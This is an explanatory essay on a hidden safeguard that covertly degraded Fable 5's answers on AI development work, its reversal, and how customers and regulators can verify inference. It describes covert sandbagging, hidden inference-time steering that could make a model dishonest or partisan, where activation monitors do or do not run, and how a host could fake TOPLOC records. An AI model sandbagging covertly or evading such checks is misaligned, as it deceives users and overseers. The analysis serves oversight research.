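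This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Some users joked that Fable would help with their research as long as they avoided certain words, which is the kind of learning Anthropic feared, but the automated attacker in Google's tests did no better when it learned the monitor's verdict. A hidden safeguard may also be least effective against its intended targets, because serious AI developers test whether their training code works and how fast it runs. They therefore have a good chance of discovering that an answer is poor, whatever the cause.

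### The objections

The first objection to spread came from Ready (2026), a software developer who runs a small travel app. On the day of the release, he pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that a user who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect. He had trained his own ranking model for the app. Many ordinary companies now do similar work, and Anthropic's examples didn't clearly distinguish it from frontier development.

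How reasonable this suspicion is depends on who is asking. Suppose Fable gives a weak answer to 5% of difficult questions anyway, and the safeguard weakens every answer it touches. If it touches a share $s$ of a user's requests, the chance that a given weak answer comes from the safeguard is

$$P = \frac{s}{s + 0.05\,(1 - s)}$$

At the average rate of 0.03%, the chance is about 0.6%, so Ready would nearly always be wrong to blame the safeguard. For an organisation where the safeguard affects 3% of requests, the chance is 38%. But users couldn't find out which group they belonged to, so they couldn't settle the question.

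The same uncertainty affects research on the model itself. WinBuzzer reported a concern that hidden degradation could distort evaluations. A researcher who tested how well Fable designs training systems might have unknowingly published degraded results as a measure of the model's ability. Customers were also paying for the weakened answers. A Reddit user quoted by Gizmodo said they would have accepted an open refusal, but compared the hidden measure to taking customers' money and poisoning their code.

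Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't used the same visible fallback as for cybersecurity and biology. He thought the inconsistency made the measure look like a way to protect a commercial lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the measure "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, and at least one former employee.

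Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory agree not to use its top model for such work, while everyone else could. His objection applies equally to a visible safeguard, so Anthropic's reversal did not address it.

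In the card, Anthropic also assessed the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. It listed the new safeguards as one factor limiting this risk, because they gave those companies less reason to use Fable for such work. Yet the first version of the safeguards deliberately made Claude less useful for some of that research without telling the researchers. The intention and scale were different, but a researcher who got a bad answer would have had trouble telling whether the safeguards or a misaligned Claude had caused it.

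### The reversal

On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, credits Maxwell Zeff of Wired with the story and quotes the company's statement to the magazine, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic gave Fortune the same apology and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

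Anthropic promised in a longer statement from its developer account that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. In the company's apps, this happens automatically and the user sees which model answered. The API blocks the request and returns a reason by default, but developers can choose to have Opus answer instead. Users who think the classifier made a mistake can report it or file an appeal.

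Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. According to the changelog, which lists the changed sections, an earlier version described different safeguards. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running with the first version, since it no longer applied. The changelog doesn't include the old wording, so readers who have only the revised card have to look for the original passage in the blog posts that quoted it.

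Lambert welcomed the change but thought it didn't fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### What a visible safeguard costs

The direct drawback is that some people with harmless requests get a weaker model. How much this matters depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Fable's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for Opus alone and 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable without those safeguards. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of difficult programming tasks, Fable scored 29.3% and Opus 13.4%. A wrongly flagged engineer would hardly notice the switch to Opus on command-line work like Terminal-Bench's, but could lose more than half of the model's value on programming tasks as hard as these.

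These scores reflect all of Fable's visible safeguards, so they don't measure the false positives of the AI development safeguard alone. thezvi supposes that a visible safeguard triggers on 0.3% of requests and a hidden one on 0.03%. The visible one would then affect 2,700 more requests per million. He still prefers it, because a hidden safeguard might make people suspicious of 3% of their requests, a hundred times as many as it affects.

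Both percentages are guesses, but comparing them shows that Anthropic's estimate left out the time unaffected users spend checking sound answers because they suspect interference. A false positive rate measures only how often a safeguard wrongly changes an answer. With a visible fallback, an affected engineer can switch to another model, appeal or ask a colleague, and everyone else can stop worrying about this particular safeguard.

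thezvi also defends Anthropic against the broader charge that hidden limits are unheard of. Every AI company trains its models to avoid some kinds of answer, and users can't see all the effects of that training. This is true, but training affects everyone who uses the model, so outsiders can study the result together. Anthropic's safeguard depended on a classifier's judgement of each request, and two people who compared notes might have been receiving different treatment.

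### Promises about the model and promises about the system

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's model spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave. It says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming). Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the June safeguard plausibly conflicted with this. Anthropic had trained the model to meet this standard, and the system that served the model then pushed it to do the opposite.

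Whether Anthropic broke the constitution is debatable. If the document applies only to what Claude chooses to do, a steered model that tries its best with reduced abilities isn't deceiving anyone. But that reading would make the promise nearly useless to users, because the answers they get depend on the weights, the prompt and any changes to the inference-time state, and a promise about training covers only the weights.

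Forethought worries more that a company could use the same means to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or to make an impartial one favour a company or a government. A hidden change at inference time can apply to one political party or a single person, and the operator can remove it within hours. Retraining a model is much slower and harder to conceal.

Governments might also pressure companies to use this ability. They already have some influence over what companies deploy. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US lifted its export controls on Fable after weeks of talks that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI also changed something during talks with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't give details. Neither case is evidence of hidden steering, and governments can legitimately get involved to test a model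 for dangers. But officials could use the same influence to ask for invisible safeguards.

Forethought proposes that companies voluntarily pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under particular conditions. An employee who discovered such an intervention would then have clear grounds to report it. Forethought also proposes that companies voluntarily publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves. A company could instead declare that its existing model spec applies equally to the model and to every system that serves it.

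If such a pledge banned only undisclosed interventions, it would have permitted Anthropic's safeguard, which the company had disclosed. Forethought therefore adds that companies must disclose such measures prominently, not in a little-known section of a system card. A stricter pledge could require a notice each time a measure affects an answer. That would have ruled out the June safeguard, but it would need exceptions for harmless changes, such as an instruction that adjusts the tone when a user seems upset.

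A useful system spec could list the subjects that trigger an intervention, the kind of change the company makes, whether it notifies users, and roughly how often it intervenes, all without revealing how to evade the classifiers. The June passage already covered most of this, but it was vague about the method and gave no measure of how much worse the answers would be.

Ready found the passage in the card on the day of the release, other writers spread it, and Anthropic changed course about a day later. Engadget's account suggests that researchers first noticed odd behaviour, but Ready, Willison and Lambert all started from the card's text. Without that text, the hidden safeguard might have lasted much longer. Disclosure worked because a few people read a very long document closely, but users still couldn't tell from it whether a particular answer was affected.

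Anthropic's statement on the new safeguard promised, "You will see this every time it happens." The promise covers only requests flagged as frontier development in Fable 5. Forethought wrote after the reversal that AI companies had not clearly made the much broader promise to avoid all hidden interventions. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic specifies for each evaluation whether it tested the model with or without the extra safeguards, as it had in June. A system spec would need this kind of reporting, but the reporting describes what Anthropic tested and doesn't limit what the company may change later.

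Even a broad pledge would depend on the company's honesty and on employees willing to report violations. Forethought considers this protection rather weak and thinks outside verification should eventually replace it, which raises the technical question of what an outsider can check.

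## Who can reach the internal state, and what customers can verify

A company can promise not to alter a model's state secretly, but the state sometimes sits on another company's machines. The insurer could run its assistant by calling the developer's API, buying the same closed model through a cloud company, using a company that hosts open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), or running such a model itself.

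| Arrangement | Who can read or change the state | Who decides how long it stays | Who can monitor activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer, within the options it offers | The developer |
| Closed model through a cloud company | The developer or the cloud company, depending on who runs the service | Whoever runs the service | Only partly public |
| Open-weight model at a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company |
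| Self-hosted model | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |

Reading and changing share a column because anyone who controls the serving engine can do both. In the first three arrangements the insurer sees only text and token counts, even for its own requests. Self-hosting gives the insurer full access to the internal state, but if it rents the GPUs, their owner could also read the memory unless the insurer uses confidential computing.

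The second row is the hardest to determine, because the same model can have different operators on the same cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention* guide says that Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on a customer's behalf) for its own API, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, and for one service on Amazon's cloud and one on Google's. Amazon is the processor for Claude on Bedrock, its general model service, and Google is the processor for a second, Google-managed version of Claude. These legal roles are a good guide to who is responsible for the data, but they don't prove who has technical access to a GPU's memory.

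### How long providers keep cached state

Providers now publish fairly specific terms for the KV cache:

| Service | Where cached state may sit | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Encrypted storage local to the GPU machine | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, at most 24 hours |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure, standard | Memory | At most one hour after last use |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure, extended | Memory, then storage local to the GPU machine | At most 24 hours |
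| Anthropic | Memory only | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, then until deletion |
| Self-hosted vLLM | GPU memory and any storage the operator adds | Until the engine reuses the space or the operator deletes the files |

Customers pay for a minimum cache lifetime, but the maximum matters more for privacy. OpenAI warns that it may keep an entry longer than the customer asked, so choosing 30 minutes doesn't set a deletion deadline. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide promises deletion "promptly, though not immediately" after the minimum but gives no upper limit. Each use also renews the minimum, so a system prompt in constant use can stay cached all day. Neither company lets customers clear the cache manually.

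Customers can avoid caching, however. Anthropic caches only when the customer requests it, except in its managed agents, which always use the cache. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later, a developer can switch to manual mode and mark nothing for caching. The insurer could do either for a sensitive claim, but would pay full price for those tokens.

According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching* page, extended retention on Azure moves keys and values to local storage when memory is full. Hosting companies sell similar options for open models. DeepInfra's *Prompt Cache Retention* page describes an option to keep a prefix for five minutes or an hour, whereas the company's ordinary caching is best-effort.

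#### What "zero data retention" leaves behind

Business customers with confidential data often negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after responding. OpenAI classes cached keys and values as "application state" and lists them as an exception on endpoints that otherwise qualify for zero retention. On older models that offer a choice, customers with zero retention get the memory-only setting by default. GPT-5.5 doesn't support that setting, and on newer models customers can set only the minimum time the cache is kept. OpenAI may therefore hold a zero-retention customer's encrypted state on its machines for up to a day.

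The cache doesn't contain the original text, as OpenAI and Anthropic both stress, but this gives customers little protection. Luo and colleagues recovered nearly all of a prompt from one layer of cached state using the model's weights. The provider has the weights, and neither OpenAI's encryption nor Anthropic's memory-only rule would stop an intruder who controls the running server.

OpenRouter's *Is implicit caching prompt retention* addresses the contractual question of whether caching counts as retention. It treats caching that a customer explicitly requests as never being retention, so only automatic caching is in dispute. This distinction is sensible as a matter of consent, but the engine stores the same vectors either way. A customer concerned about what an intruder could find should ask where the vectors are stored and for how long.

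When Google runs Claude on its own cloud, it keeps hashes as cache keys for prompt caching and doesn't use them for anything else. According to Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* page, its additional protections for "Customer Data" don't apply to these hashes. A customer can have caching disabled for a project. A hash doesn't reveal the text, but someone who obtained it and knew how Google computed it could confirm a correct guess of the text, unless the calculation included a secret.

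#### When safety monitoring needs the text

For the most capable models, the ordinary text log is a bigger exposure than the cache. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page applies the 30-day retention rule to Fable 5 and its successors on every platform that offers them, and Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Cached state lasts only a few minutes, so it adds little to that exposure. The cache matters most under zero retention, where it may be the only copy left.

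According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, Amazon keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with Anthropic. Amazon checks the traffic automatically, and its own staff may review what a classifier flags. Keeping the text from Anthropic appears to be a change, since at the June launch AWS required customers to opt into a mode called "provider data share" before they could use Fable 5. Eligible customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon plans to let them store the data themselves and hold the encryption keys.

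The same page describes Bedrock's security model as "zero operator access", subject to these exceptions. A customer who read only the name could easily miss that Amazon staff may review flagged Fable conversations.

OpenAI is trying to monitor for misuse without keeping readable text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the prompts. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's published terms now include the system, but they also let OpenAI withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after written notice, and in some cases its staff may then read flagged content. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says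 the company always keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

### Whether the monitors travel with the model

A developer's activation monitor needs access to the running model, so a cloud-hosted copy has the monitor only if somebody installs it there. There is good evidence that Fable 5 on Bedrock has some real-time safeguard. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page describes classifiers that block cybersecurity and biology requests, either before the model starts or partway through an answer.

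It isn't public whether those classifiers read activations. Amazon's billing rules give a small clue. Customers pay nothing for a prompt blocked "before inference begins", but they pay for any tokens the model generates before a later block. An activation probe can't score a prompt until the model has processed some of it, so the early blocks seem to come from something else, unless Amazon uses "inference" to mean only generating the answer. The later blocks could come from a probe or from a separate classifier that reads the text.

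Anthropic's June system card says a probe screens all of Fable's traffic, which, read literally, includes traffic through Bedrock. I'd guess the probe does run there, because it takes little compute, it is fitted to one set of weights, and leaving it out would give attackers an obvious way to avoid it. But no public document confirms this for Bedrock specifically.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't automatically get the developer's monitors, and can remove any that come with it. A hosting company that wants a probe has to train or adapt one, and retest it on every fine-tuned version it serves.

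### Tools for reading and changing activations

Anyone who runs an open model can read and change its activations with ordinary software. PyTorch, the library that most open models run on, lets a developer attach a function called a hook to any layer. The hook receives the layer's output each time the model runs. It can copy the activation to a file, as a probe's developer would, or return a different one, which is enough to apply a steering vector.

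Researchers have built more convenient tools on top of this. TransformerLens gives the internal parts of many models standard names, so the same experiment works on several of them. nnsight lets a researcher write out a series of readings and changes, then carries them out during a single run. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can load a steering vector from a file.

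Production engines are harder to work with. To save time, they often record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it, and a replay skips any hook written in Python. They also mix tokens from many customers in one batch, a difficulty Khatri described for vLLM. An operator can turn off replay, which slows the engine, or build code into the engine to read the internal state, as GateWatch does.

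The amount of data is another limit. One layer's activation in Llama-3-8B takes up 8,192 bytes per token, and all 32 layers take up

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes per token}$$

Saving every activation for the insurer's 10,000-token request would take about 2.6 GB, twice the size of the KV cache, so operators usually read one or a few layers and keep only the score.

Changing cached state takes no special tool, because engines that move blocks to disk or other machines already have code for loading them back.

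An ordinary text API gives a hosting company's customers none of this. But the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded research service in the United States, lets researchers read and change activations without owning the hardware. It runs large open models on shared machines and accepts experiments written with nnsight. A commercial host could offer something similar, though it would have to isolate each customer's experiments from other customers' requests.

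### TOPLOC, a receipt for a computation

Suppose the insurer pays a hosting company to run a 16-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. The host could save money by running a compressed version, a smaller model, or a shorter prompt, and the answers might look much the same. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) proposed that the host send a small record of its activations with each answer. Anyone with the same weights can then check the record.

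An ordinary hash won't do, because two honest machines rarely get exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the numbers next to 256 are 255 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

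GPUs reduce the problem by adding at higher precision, but they don't remove it, because different GPU models, engine versions and batch sizes change the order of operations. An honest host would therefore often fail an exact hash check.

TOPLOC therefore records only the largest activations, which rounding changes least in relative terms, and allows small differences. For every 32 new tokens, the host does the following:

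1. It takes the activations of the model's last layer for all 32 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B that is 32 × 4,096, or 131,072 numbers.
2. It picks the 128 numbers with the largest size and notes their positions.
3. It finds a polynomial that returns the right value at each of those positions.

With $v_i$ as the 16-bit value at position $i$ and $p$ as a prime number just below 65,536, the polynomial satisfies

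$$P(i) \equiv v_i \pmod p$$

for all 128 positions. (The host first shortens the positions so that they also fit in 16 bits.) A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. Two more bytes describe how the host shortened the positions, which makes 258 bytes in total. The full activations would take up 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as many. For a 320-token answer, the insurer would receive ten records totalling 2,580 bytes.

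The polynomial saves space because the host doesn't have to list the positions. The checker finds them by running the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and picking the 128 largest activations. It then evaluates the polynomial at those positions. If the host ran the same model on the same text, most of the positions agree and the values nearly match.

If the host ran something else, the largest activations are in different places, and the polynomial returns effectively random numbers. Eight of the 16 bits in each value give its rough size (the exponent). A random number would match those eight bits about once in 256 tries, so on average fewer than one of 128 positions would match by chance. Real substitutes, particularly a compressed version of the same model, can match at more positions than that, so the check also measures how far the remaining bits differ.

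#### Accuracy and cost

In their experiments, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt and numerical precision, with no false positives. The method worked across different GPUs and orderings of the arithmetic. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the answer, because the checker already has the whole text and can process it in parallel, as in prefill.

A perfect score in a limited set of tests is encouraging but doesn't establish an error rate for a large service. For example, no errors in 1,000 honest runs would still be consistent with a true rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false accusations per million answers. An insurer would want to see repeated failures before accusing anyone.

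An insurer wouldn't have to check every request. If a host cheats on a share $s$ of requests and the insurer checks $n$ at random, the chance of missing the fraud is $(1-s)^n$. A host that cheats on 5% of requests would go undetected in 100 checks 0.6% of the time. The checks have to be unpredictable, and the host must commit to its records before it learns which ones the insurer will check.

In 2025, Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, trained a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, partly on answers generated by strangers' computers. It used TOPLOC to check that those computers had run the right model.

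#### A gap in the record

A TOPLOC record shows that somebody ran the promised model over the finished text, but on its own it doesn't show that the model wrote it. A dishonest host could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run the promised model over it once, and send a valid record. That single pass costs the host far less than generating the answer token by token with the promised model.

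The same gap limits what the check reveals about tampering. If a steering vector or a corrupted cache changed the activations while an otherwise honest host recorded them, the checker's clean copy would produce different numbers and the check would probably fail. The check could therefore catch an accident such as SGLang's misdirected cache lookups, but a host that wanted to hide its steering could produce the record afterwards with an unmodified model.

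### Checking the tokens themselves

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close much of this gap by checking how the model chose each token. A model normally picks tokens partly at random, which gives a dishonest host plenty of room to explain away an odd answer. In their main method, Token-DiFR, the host and the checker agree on a seed, a starting number that makes the sequence of random choices repeatable. One common way to choose the token is

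$$x_t = \arg\max_v \left( \frac{\ell_v}{T} + g_v \right)$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, $T$ is the temperature (which sets how varied the text is), and $g_v$ is random noise computed from the seed. With the same seed, an honest host and the checker nearly always choose the same token.

When they disagree, we can use the size of the gap to judge whether rounding is the cause. If the insurer's copy gives "Dear" a total of 5.02 and "Hi" 5.00, rounding could easily explain why the host wrote "Hi". If "Hi" had only 2.00, rounding would be a poor explanation, and several such cases in one letter would be strong evidence that the host ran something else.

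The host sends nothing extra, because the answer itself serves as the evidence. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit compressed model from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 output tokens. It also detected simulated bugs and sampling errors. Text from a cheaper model would usually fail the check, because the promised model would have chosen different words with the agreed seed.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two output tokens to detect 4-bit compression with the same AUC. The host multiplies each activation by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, and the checker does the same and measures the distance between the two vectors. This takes 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods. Activation-DiFR suits quick checks of the model's arithmetic, while Token-DiFR also checks the choice of words. The researchers released their code for use with vLLM.

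To use these methods, the checker needs the exact weights, the full prompt and the sampling settings, but not identical hardware. If the host legitimately adds a hidden system prompt, the check fails until the host reveals it.

### What a closed model's customers can check

Customers of Claude, GPT or Gemini don't have the weights, so they can't use TOPLOC or DiFR directly. Even if the developer published a record with every answer, customers would have nothing to compare it with.

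Customers can only compare outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a service many times and tested statistically whether the answers came from the same distribution as a reference. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. This is a useful and inexpensive check for open models.

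For a closed model, the test can only compare the service's answers with its own earlier ones. A change could come from updated weights, an edited system prompt, compression or a steering vector, and the test can't distinguish between them. It also has little chance of finding an intervention aimed at a few requests. Fable's hidden safeguard was expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, so 1,000 typical prompts would have included 0.3 affected ones on average. A tester who already suspected that the safeguard targeted AI development work would have had a better chance, but only by comparing Fable's answers with those of a version without the safeguard, which customers couldn't get.

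Attestation could let customers verify more without revealing the weights, if the developer added a fingerprint of the weights to the signed record. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such tools give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and lists software updates and appeals among the difficulties. A fingerprint can show that the program hasn't changed, but someone still has to inspect the program, with the developer's permission, to establish that it doesn't steer certain answers.

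### What outside evaluators have seen

Evaluators get more access than customers do, but the published arrangements fall well short of unrestricted access to activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to weights and activations. White-box auditors can search for hidden behaviour more efficiently and test explanations of it directly. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and the developer's own test results.

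Most progress since then has been between these two extremes. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, which customers see only in summary. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given British and American government testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, and direct access to its classifiers' scores. These scores provide some information about a monitor, which would be valuable to an attacker, but they don't let testers look for signals that the monitor misses.

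Access to documents has led to the most pointed public criticism. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It shared additional non-public material with METR for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. The review is good evidence that an outsider can get confidential information and still disagree in public. But documents give only a second-hand account of a model's internals, limited to what the developer measured and chose to share.

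Regulators have broader powers on paper. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though a developer could dispute how much access a particular inquiry needs. The law set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

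An evaluator with full white-box access would still be examining a copy provided for the test. To apply the findings to the answers customers receive, somebody would have to check that the production system runs the same weights without undisclosed changes. TOPLOC and DiFR suggest how a regulator could do this if it held the weights, or could run its checks on a machine inside the company that the company didn't control. The company would log its seeds and records, the regulator would pick requests at random, and customers would learn only whether those requests had passed. Because the regulator would see the prompts, the scheme would also need an exception to zero data retention, or customers who agreed to take part.
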